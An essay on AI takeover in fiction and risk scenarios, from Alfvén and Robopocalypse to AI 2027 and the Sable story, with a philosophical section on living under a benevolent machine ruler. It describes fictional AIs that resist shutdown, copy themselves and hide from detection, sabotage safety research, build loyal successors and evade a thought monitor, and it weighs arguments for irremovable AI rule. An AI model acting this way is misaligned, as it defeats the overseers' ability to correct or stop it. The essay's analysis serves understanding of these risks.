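The historian assures readers that computers have no lust for power because they have never needed it, but mentions elsewhere that all production would automatically stop if people revolted. The computers could therefore starve any rebellion, so they have little need to want power.

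### What Swedish readers made of it

The Swedish publisher Bonniers released the book in late 1966 under Alfvén's pen name. Lundh reports that one critic wondered whether the author had been generated in a computer laboratory. The book was an immediate success, and Alfvén's name became public within weeks. The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl planned an opera with a synthetic voice as its only soloist, and told reporters that he would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer. He died in 1968, as he was about to start composing. According to Manifund, an opera was finally staged in 2022 at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, where Alfvén had been a professor.

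Lundh thinks the book takes no clear position for or against technology, but the historian Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, calls it a dark satire whose obvious moral is that people should not become enslaved to large and vulnerable computer systems. The satirical reading seems stronger, because the narrator's reassurances get more alarming as the book goes on. Alfvén also had some experience of experts' reassurances, having helped to develop Sweden's nuclear power programme before becoming one of the first to warn against it.

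The book's political influence is harder to establish. The historian on Manifund says that it stirred up debate among politicians and intellectuals, but he was raising money to republish it. Ilshammar considers it ahead of its time. He counted the proposals and questions about computing in the Swedish parliament and found that they clearly increased only from 1968 and became sharply more critical between 1969 and 1970. The public row came with the 1970 census and led to what he describes as the world's first data act.

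That row was about privacy, because Swedes feared that the state would know too much about them. Alfvén had worried that people would lose the skills they needed to manage without their machines. A data act that limited what officials stored couldn't prevent that.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people could lose control in much the way Alfvén described, without any AI setting out to take it. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to look after people. Voting and spending would still give people some influence, but a company that no longer needed workers could use its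 wealth to shape the laws, and a government that no longer needed taxpayers could more easily ignore voters.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge of slow decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Alfvén's manager would soon go bankrupt if he insisted on understanding every plan before he approved it. Countries face the same pressure.

Alfvén's account differs from the paper's in that it depends on more than convenience. His ministers lose power through a deception, and people give up the last of their control only after a disaster has killed most of them. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither event. They also expect people to fare worse. Alfvén's machines keep everyone in luxury, at least until the supercomputers finish their calculations, whereas the paper describes a possible economy in which people can no longer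 afford what they need to live.

One objection is that people would have AI advisers too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and others doubted that people with loyal and very capable advisers would drift into powerlessness, since they could ask where events were heading and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system loyal to its user doesn't make society as a whole serve people. Every company could have a loyal adviser, and each adviser could correctly recommend replacing the staff before a competitor did.

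The citizens in Alfvén's novel have excellent computer advisers and always follow their advice. As long as Proposal No. 1 is the best by the citizens' own standards, the automatic voter merely saves them trouble. But it could be disastrous if the computers have begun to apply a standard of their own, because the citizens have no way to find out.

Another objection is that people can own things without working. Shareholders and pensioners already live on income from other people's labour, and they might live on income from machines. But ownership depends on a government that enforces it, and the paper warns that governments may have less reason to do so. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that institutions adopt new technology slowly and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Alfvén's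 displaced workers also take jobs looking after the machines, but they keep those jobs only until the machines can do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how far the process has gone. The outcome depends largely on whether people would notice in time and act together while institutions still needed them. The critics have a good point here, because Alfvén gives his citizens no newspapers, unions or opposition parties that might have warned them.

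### A robot in politics

In John Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983), only one robot rises to power. The narrator is a household robot in early twenty-first-century America whose "asimov circuits", meant to stop him from harming people, have failed "quite comprehensively" (Antick Musings, *Tik-Tok by John Sladek*, 2023). He kills a blind girl and paints a mural over the stain, and the mural makes him famous as an artist. He commits many more crimes, gets rich partly through private health care, and becomes Vice President of the United States, although the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's describes him only as a candidate.

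The robot narrator needs money, a reputation and helpers who don't ask questions, just as a human crook would. His best protection is that people think of robots as appliances. "Who would want to hear that his toaster was plotting to kill him?" he asks, in a passage that a reader at Worlds Without End quotes.

The same reader says that Tik-Tok comes to regard the circuits as a delusion robots have about themselves. This is worse for the humans than a fault in one robot, which the makers could recall. If the circuits never worked in any robot, people have been relying on robots to behave well without them.

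A vice president is not a dictator, and Congress can remove him, so by a strict definition the book stops short of a takeover. Sladek is more interested in how little a killer has to change to succeed in business and politics. The satire works because Tik-Tok gets no special power and rises through markets and elections that were already open to anyone ruthless enough.

### Hiding in the network

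In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program to get into other computers and copy itself there. The university discovers it and expels him. He keeps working on the program, gives it the ability to avoid detection, and eventually loses track of it. By the time it contacts him three years later, it has spread through computers across North America and developed a mind.

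P-1 can take computing power without permission, but it can't carry equipment into a building, so it needs Gregory's help to acquire a new kind of memory. This draws the attention of the American military, which decides P-1 is a security risk and storms the building. Gregory is shot. P-1 sets off explosives that kill everyone inside and apparently destroy it as well. Some months later, Gregory's partner, Linda, types P-1's old call sign at a terminal in Waterloo and gets an answer in pig Latin telling her to cool it.

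Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* is told in the third person. By the end, the program is beyond anyone's control but doesn't rule anybody, so the novel depicts a loss of control and not yet a takeover. It skips the three years in which P-1 develops a mind, so readers never learn how a self-copying program came to have opinions. But most of what P-1 does follows from two behaviors that don't require a mind, spreading and hiding, both of which its programmer, Gregory, built into it.

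### Open war

In Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos takes control by force. Nicholas Wasserman, a scientist, creates Archos to see how far artificial intelligence can go. It tells him that he has made humanity obsolete, and when he tries to destroy it, it removes the oxygen from his sealed laboratory. Over the following months, household robots begin to injure their owners as Archos tests how people will respond. Then, at what survivors call Zero Hour, cars hunt pedestrians, planes crash and lifts drop their passengers. Archos puts millions of people in labour camps.

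Archos loses the war. Its early attacks had already led a congresswoman to propose a robot defence law, and its open violence gives the survivors a common enemy. Scattered groups learn to reprogram captured machines and then to coordinate. Some humanoid robots break free of Archos and join them, and one of these robots destroys Archos in Alaska. Alfvén's computers never face such an alliance because their takeover has no single moment that would prompt people to start fighting.

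Wilson's narrator is a human soldier, Cormac Wallace, who finds a black cube of recordings from the war and writes down what he sees and hears in them. Archos, the AI that lost the war, chose what to store in the cube, and it included the deeds of the people who beat it. *Robogenesis* (2014) comes closer to having an AI narrator. Its chapters follow various people and robots, but Arayt Shah, an earlier version of Archos that is preparing its own war, narrates the short introductions that connect them.

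The table compares what each author has to supply and what each passes over.

| Novel | What the machine needs first | What it needs later | Who could have stopped it | What the author leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Tale of the Big Computer* | Routine work, and people who trust its answers | Courts, government, and control of its own repair and production | Managers and ministers while they still understood the work, then maintenance staff | Any country that refuses to join in |
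| *Tik-Tok* | Freedom from his safety circuits, and owners who suspect nothing | Money, fame, accomplices and votes | Anyone willing to suspect a robot | Whether the circuits work in any robot |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | Connected computers and a way to stay hidden | More memory, and a human partner | Gregory before he released it, or an alert computer operator | How the program becomes a mind |
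| *Robopocalypse* | A way out of the laboratory, and robots in homes and streets | Factories and captive labour | Wasserman, or lawmakers after the first attacks | How one program commands machines from rival manufacturers |

### Two novels from 2026

Recent novelists can combine these routes because readers already depend on connected machines. In Alan Safahi's *Utopia: The First Awakening*, the takeover begins as a handover and turns into a war. The superintelligence, Hexelon, runs the factories, power grids, water plants and hospitals of a supposed paradise. Safahi (2026) explains in *Please Don't Let the AI Read This* that nobody thinks of this as arming a computer, because it is "just good service".

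The last human check on Hexelon is a line of code that makes it wait for a person's approval. Eli Haman, a brilliant and damaged man, changes the line so that Hexelon proceeds without approval, then goes to bed. Before he wakes, Hexelon has cut the power across a continent and its street robots are herding people. By mid-morning the power is back on and everything works better than it did the day before.

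The survivors spend months secretly planning to cut the whole network at once, but Hexelon has predicted the date. "We are keeping an appointment it made for us," one character says. When they cut the network, its machines carry out orders it gave them in advance. Millions die in a plague, hidden sabotage follows, and an attack through the oceans ruins them for generations. Humanity narrowly survives because people who fear one another stick together, and Hexelon's records contained almost no examples of that.

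Safahi says he wrote the plot to answer sensible people who ask how a computer without hands could hurt anyone. He answers that people themselves will have given it the means. Hexelon feels nothing, not even hatred. Safahi adds that present-day AI wants nothing and that humans still control the dangerous choices, such as whether to remove people from decisions because people are slow.

This explanation is close to Alfvén's, but the plots differ. Alfvén's managers stop making decisions because checking the machine has become pointless, and no single person is to blame. In *Utopia*, human approval seems to work until one man, Haman, deletes it from the code. The takeover therefore has a villain and a date, as it does in *Colossus*, where the President gives an irreversible order. Haman's role also makes the problem look easier than it is, since a second person checking changes to the code might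 have stopped him, while a second manager would have made no difference in Alfvén's world.

In *Carbon Zero*, by Craig Stanfill, a computer scientist who spent forty years working on AI, the machine spreads through computer networks. The novel is set around Boston, about ten years from now. According to a column on the opinion site Townhall, an AI agent called Xerxes escapes from the laboratory, moves between servers and captures other AI agents to help with its mission. It anticipates what people will do, and the power grid suffers major breakdowns. But Xerxes stays under the control of its creator, the head of an AI company and the book's main villain.

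On that description, *Carbon Zero* is about a man who uses an AI to seize power, and it becomes a story of AI takeover only if Xerxes stops obeying him. The columnist finished the book on the day the news broke about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and thought the news resembled the novel's premise. The column ends with a discount offer for the book. Both cases involve an escape from a test environment, but nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

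## How the machine rules

Hexelon, in Alan Safahi's *Utopia*, takes over a continent in one night. It then has to keep the electricity running and the water clean for people who never asked it to. Many takeover novels cover this stage briefly or fill it with horror. The machine in *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* shuts people in separate rooms, and JENNI in *After World* arranges humanity's extinction. A few novels imagine rulers that want their subjects alive and reasonably happy, which makes them harder to condemn.

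A ruler that also narrates has an advantage over ordinary governments, because it can call an order a suggestion and a confinement a routine.

### The ship that locked its doors

Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015) takes place on a starship carrying two thousand people to a moon twelve light years from Earth. The journey lasts about 170 years, so only the first generation volunteered for it. Devi, the chief engineer, asks the ship's AI to write an account of the voyage, which makes up the whole novel except for the first and last pages. The AI is bad at this at first. When Devi tells it to get to the point, it replies that there are many points and that it needs an algorithm for setting priorities. The Mumpsimus' *Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2015) notes that telling stories helps the AI make sense of its mass of details. Storytelling is also decent training for governing, since a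 ruler has to decide what matters most.

For most of the voyage, the ship looks after the air and soil and leaves people to run their own affairs. Then the moon proves deadly, and the settlers' disagreement about what to do next turns violent. "We intervened," the ship reports. It locks every door between its twenty-four habitats and puts out the fires with artificial rain. Some of the settlers ask what gives it the right. According to Strange Horizons, it answers "WE ARE THE RULE OF LAW" in a chorus of a thousand voices, just below the volume at which sound hurts.

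This claim is odd because the rule of law ordinarily requires whoever is in charge to obey the law too, and the ship has just put itself in charge. *Postcapitalism in Space* (Hassler-Forest, 2023), a chapter on Robinson's utopian fiction, opens with a quotation that counts the rule of law as a technology, along with language and justice. If it is one, perhaps a machine can run it as it runs the air supply, although people can usually stop using a technology when they have finished with it.

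The ship's next actions are more reassuring than its speech. It brokers an agreement that lets nearly half the settlers stay to colonise another moon while the rest turn back for Earth, two centuries away. The ship permanently loses its power over those who stay. It spends the return journey keeping the others alive, gets the survivors home, and burns up on its last pass around the Sun.

Robinson plainly admires the ship, but the ship ended the fighting and also gives the only account of it. Because the ship travels with one group, readers never learn what happened to the people who chose to live without it. Comparing the two groups would tell readers the most about the ship's rule.

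### The ruler that makes no mistakes

Neal Shusterman's *Thunderhead* (2018) is the second book of a trilogy set in a world where medicine has abolished natural death. An AI called the Thunderhead controls nearly everything in what Plugged In's *Thunderhead* calls a near utopia. But it may not interfere with scythes, the officials who keep the population steady by choosing people to "glean", or permanently kill. Shelf Awareness' *YA Review* (2017) compares this to the separation of church and state. Most of the book follows human characters in the third person, but the Thunderhead comments in its own voice between chapters.

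In the publisher's description, reproduced in Bookclubs' *Thunderhead*, the Thunderhead says, "Humans learn from their mistakes. I cannot. I make no mistakes." The line is partly a complaint, though it sounds like a boast. In Publishers Weekly's *Four Questions for Neal Shusterman*, Shusterman called the Thunderhead a "god-in-training" that loves humanity and slowly realises that people need to fail, sometimes painfully, to grow. Greater competence wouldn't help, because the better the Thunderhead runs the world, the fewer failures its subjects have to learn from.

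Those subjects are healthy, comfortable and free to do most things except govern. The Thunderhead marks persistent troublemakers as "unsavory" and stops talking to them. This is a heavy, though nonviolent, penalty for people who have had its friendly voice for company since childhood.

The Thunderhead's one legal restriction is weak. Some of the newer scythes enjoy killing, and they plan to murder a principled colleague, Scythe Anastasia. The Thunderhead is supposed only to watch, but according to Black Gate's *Constant Killing, Machiavellian Schemes, and Political Intrigue*, it steers Greyson Tolliver, a teenager training to become one of its officers, into life as an undercover agent. He loses his career, his name and his good standing. The Gazette describes the Thunderhead as using him "like a tool". Anastasia deserves protection, but the person harmed is a boy who adored the Thunderhead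 and would have found it very hard to refuse.

Fantasy Literature's *Thunderhead by Neal Shusterman* describes the machine's reflections as sympathetic at first but increasingly sour. In one, the machine distinguishes freedom, which leads to growth, from permission, which "allows evil to flourish". Every legal system draws a similar line, but here the machine draws it alone and no court can overrule it.

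Near the end, a faction of scythes sinks the island city where their own leaders meet. The Thunderhead makes devices all over the world scream, marks everybody except Greyson as unsavory, and falls silent, though it goes on running everything. Because of a few scythes' crime, billions of people can no longer ask it questions, and they learn that it never had to talk to them. Shusterman's worst villains are human, and *The Toll* (2019), the last book, leaves the Thunderhead in charge of the Earth. He seems to prefer its rule to the alternatives, though he has also shown that it can act in anger.

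### A voice in the head

In Stuart Turton's *The Last Murder at the End of the World* (2024), a black fog has killed everyone on Earth except the inhabitants of one small island. The safe zone covers the island and half a mile of sea (Talking About Books, 2024). Three scientists, known as the elders, live on the island with 122 villagers. Abi, the AI who narrates, speaks inside the villagers' heads and hears their thoughts.

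The villagers work, look after one another and hold a celebration every evening. According to Kirkus Reviews, they also fall asleep at 8:45 every night whether they want to or not, can have their memories wiped, and die at 60. Hardly any of them object. Abi's explanation, quoted by Crime Fiction Lover, is that people who have heard a voice in their heads all their lives easily mistake it for their own.

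One of the elders, Niema, dies violently, and everyone on the island loses their memory of that night. Publishers Weekly's *The Last Murder at the End of the World* puts the gap at twelve hours. Niema's death has also brought down the barrier against the fog, so a villager named Emory has to solve the murder quickly. The witnesses remember nothing, though the narrator, Abi, may well remember everything. Provo Library Staff Reviews (2025) describes being absorbed in the islanders' troubles until a remark from Abi is a reminder that she can't even say whether she knows more than she is telling. SleuthSayers titled its 2025 article about her *Dear Abi, or the Ultimate Unreliable Narrator*.

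Abi is surprisingly frank about the way the villagers live. In a passage that Buried Under Books' *The Last Murder at the End of the World* quotes, she calls their daily routine "a knot so familiar that none of them notice how tightly it binds them". She can say this because she is addressing outsiders, and the villagers can't hear this part. Robinson's ship, by contrast, writes a record that its passengers might one day consult, and the Thunderhead often sounds as if it wants posterity's good opinion.

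It is less clear who rules the island. Niema designed the system and gave Abi her instructions, and Emory eventually learns that Niema also grew the villagers in a laboratory to serve. Crime Fiction Lover remarks that Niema goes on controlling them after her death. So the island began as a human dictatorship administered by a machine, and humans lost control of it when Niema, the only person who understood the orders, could no longer change them. Turton doesn't present the result as a model to follow. Buried Under Books found the conclusion "wonderful and disturbing".

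### A message on every phone

*I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (joec, 2026), a short story by an anonymous writer, takes place on the first morning of machine rule. Seth, a teenager dreading his college applications, wakes at 5:14 on the first of August and reaches for his phone. The screen is green, the camera light is on, and the phone wishes him good morning by name. Seth narrates, so the reader sees the machine from outside, but the AI does most of the talking in the opening scene.

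It tells him six things. He and his family are safe. It is an AI, it controls every device connected to the internet, and for practical purposes it is now responsible for the planet. It can make anyone unconscious at once, and do worse if necessary. For the next month he must keep a charged device within reach or stay indoors near wifi. For several months it will need people to do physical work, for which it pays well, and nobody will suffer for declining. He may ask it anything.

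The third announcement is the most unusual because the AI says that it has just described a threat and "won't insult you by calling it something else". Asimov's Machines hid what they were doing so that people wouldn't be angry, and Williamson's humanoids called their threats service. This AI is more open than they were, but Seth is no safer. His phone works like an invisible dog fence, so if he walks out of range without it, he will feel a tingling and then something stronger. In the same message, the AI tells him that his battery is at 32 per cent and advises him to charge it.

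The offer of paid work has an easily missed time limit, since the AI expects to need human hands for only several months. During that time, people could in principle bargain with it by refusing to work. Afterward, it would need another reason to be polite, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument about governments that no longer depend on their workers would apply to it too.

joec leaves the judging to the reader in this scene. Seth finds it a bit odd that the message leads with his safety. On learning that the machine could knock him out, or worse, he breathes a sigh and settles himself more comfortably under his blanket.

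| Story | What people keep | What they lose | Can they leave, refuse or remove the ruler? | How it uses force | The author's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aurora* | Self-government, except in the emergency | Free movement while the doors are locked | Nearly half leave. Those aboard would die without it. | Locked doors, rain, a very loud voice | Admiring |
| *Thunderhead* | Health, comfort, private choices | Any share in government | They can misbehave and lose its company, but can't remove it. | Silence, and people it steers | Fond, with reservations |
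| *The Last Murder at the End of the World* | Work, friends, evening celebrations | Private thoughts, some memories, life after 60 | The fog kills anyone who leaves. Emory can ask questions. | Sleep and forgetting | Uneasy |
| "I Did This Without Your Knowledge" | Family, money, the right to turn down work | A month of going out without a device, and any say in who is in charge | The announcement offers no way out. | A warning pain, then unconsciousness | Open in the first scene |

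### The kindly master

None of these rulers is cruel, but the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that still applies to them. He belongs to a school of thought called republicanism, which takes its idea of liberty from ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines that liberty as *non-domination*, or independence from arbitrary power.

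In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024), freedom means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". On a more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Pettit's standard counterexample is a slave whose gentle master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with him, but he is still a slave. Pettit traces the example to the Romans in an interview with Persuasion.

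A master's power matters even if he never uses it, because the slave has to keep him in a good mood and the slave's whole life depends on his staying kind. The Thunderhead's subjects discover this dependence on the day it stops speaking. Pettit would say that they lost no freedom that day, because the Thunderhead could have done the same on any earlier day. Sawyer's Webmind is a harder case for him. It interferes with hardly anyone and does a great deal of good, but it would still count as a master because nobody can switch it off.

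Pettit accepts government but objects to arbitrary power, by which he means power that the people living under it can't control. He gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and says to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend then refuses him a drink, the friend is following his instructions. People could hand a great deal of power to a machine on such terms, as long as they could get it back by asking. By this standard, the settlers who leave Robinson's ship become free of its power, but the passengers who remain do not, however well it treats them.

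*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) addresses a challenge from the American philosopher Niko Kolodny, who doubts that freedom of this kind should play such a large part in deciding what laws and states ought to do. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that what people rightly resent is inferiority, having to stand below another person. The distinction hardly matters for slaves, who suffer both inferiority and a lack of freedom, but it matters a lot when the ruler is a machine. If an AI isn't a person, living under one needn't put anyone below another person, and a society in which all human beings are equally powerless might satisfy Kolodny better than the present one does.

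Pettit's objection still applies after that change, provided the machine has a will. A thermostat controls people's surroundings too, but it has no will, so nobody depends on its goodwill. AI narrators show a will throughout these novels. The ship considers history and decides to intervene, and the Thunderhead forms opinions about which freedoms people deserve.

### The case for a better ruler

The best reply is that people already live under powers they didn't choose. Nobody chooses the country of their birth, and few could leave it easily. David Hume made this point in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), against philosophers who held that anyone who remains in a country has consented to its government. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Robinson's passengers, born during the voyage,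 are in exactly that position, and everyone else is to some degree. If a ruler is unacceptable because its subjects didn't choose it, then so were most governments in history, however well or badly they governed.

Bad and average governments both kill people. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. A ruler that halved that number would save about 600,000 people a year, even if it did nothing about war or disease. Anyone who rejects such a ruler to stay independent owes an explanation to the people who will die as a result.

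The blogger Scott Alexander argues for something close to this in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He rejects "successionism", the view that AIs should replace people or override their interests. He defends "handoverism", the view that putting AIs in positions of control might serve people's interests well, as long as the AIs really share people's aims. He regards the state as a service provider. He argues that cities would use robots to collect rubbish if robots did it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

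The comparison with rubbish is the weaker part of his case, because a city can cancel the contract with its rubbish collectors. His argument about tyrants is much stronger. He writes that would-be dictators in a democracy fail because they need workers and soldiers, who would refuse to go along. AI could replace both, and whoever commanded the machines would need to succeed only once to keep power for ever. On this reasoning, an off switch is dangerous too, because the person who controls it may end up controlling everyone. A machine ruler that nobody can dismiss would avoid this danger, because no would-be dictator could take control of it.

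That answers Pettit in his own terms, since being at the mercy of a president with an obedient robot army is also domination. But the point about needing to succeed only once also counts against letting a machine rule permanently. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a good ruler goes bad, through a fault, tampering or a slow change in its aims. The chance that it stays good for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If nobody can remove it, people should expect about 37 bad years in that century. If they can replace a bad ruler within five years with a good one that has the same yearly risk, they should expect about five.

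The 1 per cent is only an illustration. A machine might copy its aims so exactly that they never drifted, although it would then preserve any original flaw just as exactly. The comparison still shows that the dispute is about permanence. A removable ruler could save the same lives on the roads, so kindness and competence are reasons to give a machine power, but not to make that power permanent. Alexander offers the only good argument for permanence, which is that people able to dismiss the ruler would misuse that ability more disastrously than the ruler would misuse its security. That may be true if a single president could dismiss it, but it is much less plausible if dismissal requires the agreement of many people who distrust one another. Alexander, though, thinks most strategies for avoiding a seizure of power would fail.

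The rulers in these books don't make his argument either. The Thunderhead could ask the world every ten years whether it should keep ruling, and it would probably win the vote. Abi would certainly win, which is why a vote alone wouldn't be enough. Her subjects would also have to be able to think about the question without her in their heads.

### Who would accept the offer

joec's story reached a score of 682 on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. Readers there vote for a good story, so the number shows that they enjoyed it and not that they would like to wake up in Seth's bedroom. People in the same circles disagree sharply about whether such a morning would be good news. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, passes on an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports some kind of handover,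 with more support inside the AI companies. Williams also calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public. Teslo's figure is one observer's estimate of a small group, much of it in San Francisco and Berkeley. Even if it is right, it says next to nothing about how everyone else would receive the message on the phone.

The disagreement became public in November 2026. Axios reported that executives at rivals of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, were attacking a view they said was common inside the company, that people should give up some decisions to superintelligent machines. A lawsuit had revealed an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny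 Conception of Democracy* replied that a democratic process would have begun by asking whether to build such machines at all. TheZvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, agreed that such a handover is a bad plan but knew of no better one, except not building superintelligence.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou recoils from a future in which loving, paternalistic machines do everything essential. His objection has little to do with who holds power. One of his examples is a friend who asked Claude to improve a speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible with software pressing the buttons. The friend had never run the game, but after a couple of days of typing requests, he held the world record. He could have stopped Claude at any moment, so nobody was dominating him, and Pettit would not object.

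## Takeover stories written by AI risk researchers

Some researchers who worry about AI write takeover stories to change what readers believe about the real world, so unlike novelists, they have to consider how likely their plots are. A *takeover scenario* is a step-by-step story of a possible takeover, written to test or explain a claim about risk. The American strategist Herman Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from Hollywood in the 1950s for his imagined nuclear wars, and military planners still write scenarios to find what they have overlooked.

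A novelist can choose any event that suits the characters or keeps up the suspense, but a scenario writer is supposed to choose one that could well follow from the last and give reasons, so that others can say where the story goes wrong. Gwern Branwen's story about Clippy is somewhere in between, because he wrote it as fiction but based it on real research.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends handing control to AIs that share people's aims, rewrote the team's drafts in a livelier style. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that millions of people have read it, including US vice president JD Vance.

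The stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy", and its introduction compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

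An unnamed narrator tells the story in the present tense, moving between a fictional American company called OpenBrain, the White House and the Chinese leadership. OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which does this research better than any human. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks, but could reward honesty only where somebody could check it. As a result, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It regards the company's rules as a nuisance, and it cares about people's wishes roughly as much as people care about those of insects.

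In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain finds that adding random noise to its AI, Agent-4, improves the AI's work on some safety problems, which suggests that Agent-4 had been sabotaging that work. A whistleblower leaks a memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story has two endings, which diverge at this decision.

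In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Officials come to depend on Agent-5 because it is a superb lobbyist and adviser, not because it can hypnotise people. According to the narrator, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have regained control. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then frighten their governments into an arms race, which fills both countries with robot factories. The two AIs go on to negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both.

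For a while, people enjoy generous incomes and cures for most diseases. In mid-2030, the AI Consensus-1 kills them with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion. It keeps scans of their brains. It also breeds humanlike creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, who sit in offices all day approving of everything.

In the "slowdown" ending, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), outside researchers join the company and it returns to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence they eventually build serves a committee of company leaders and officials. Rodriguez and Cox describe this as an irreversible concentration of power, so even the hopeful ending leaves most people without a say. The scenario doesn't recommend either course.

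The narrator is not an AI and is far more reliable than Proteus or Abi. Right after the vote, the narrator reveals that the danger was real and that OpenBrain's fixes had failed. The committee members never learn this. They have only warning signs that could all be false alarms, and a competitor close behind. A reader who thinks them foolish is relying on what the narrator revealed, which a real committee wouldn't know.

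Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a good objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which is that the AI's abilities advance rapidly in the plot while everyone else's defences stay much the same. A world that can cure most diseases in 2029 should also have better protection against a new virus in 2030. A possible reply is that Consensus-1 would have designed much of that protection. The question is then whether people would let a single system run everything, including their defences against it.

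### How the predictions have done

Kokotajlo and colleagues put dates and figures on the early part of their takeover story, so readers can check that part against events, which they can't yet do with most such stories. Kokotajlo had done the same in a 2021 scenario. The team says he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, among other things, though he also got many things wrong.

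The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published the first assessment of the scenario's accuracy, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It averaged the results by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 per cent.

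| Subject | What the authors predicted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
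| China's best models behind America's, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China starts to nationalise its AI research, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

The last two rows come from the AI Futures Project's latest grading, published in August 2026. The group estimates that progress has been roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. At 75 per cent of that pace, AI could take over a leading company's programming in mid-2027. The group considers the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because of China, and its biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. Revenue has been higher than predicted, and one of the graders commented on Second Thoughts that it had moved further ahead since the first report.

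The rise from 65 per cent doesn't show that progress sped up by the same amount, because the group dropped some old predictions between the two gradings. These included the predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025, one of which had been among the clearest misses. The group is also grading its own work, although it publishes its figures and has admitted an error in a graph that accompanied the original forecast.

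The title of *AI 2027* also causes some confusion. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030. If the predicted events don't happen in 2027, the authors can fairly say they never thought them more likely than not by then, so the scenario is harder to refute than its dates suggest.

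Critics have also made predictions with specific dates. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of that year, nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. The first prediction already looks doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face.

The grades so far are little evidence about takeover. AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends and warns that its later forecasts are much less certain. Someone could predict OpenAI's revenue accurately and still be wrong about whether an AI would want to kill people. It will be more useful to see whether developers find systems like Agent-4 working against them, and whether the companies stop when they do.

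### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. The middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story about an AI called Sable. The story is in the third person, but much of it follows Sable's reasoning as it considers one plan after another. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten summarises the plot.

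An AI company runs Sable on all its computers to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. Sable isn't supposed to think about improving itself, and a smaller AI monitors its thoughts to make sure it doesn't. But the thoughts closest to the forbidden ones are the most useful, so Sable gradually develops a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise. It then arranges for its new aims to survive in the weaker version that the company sells to the public.

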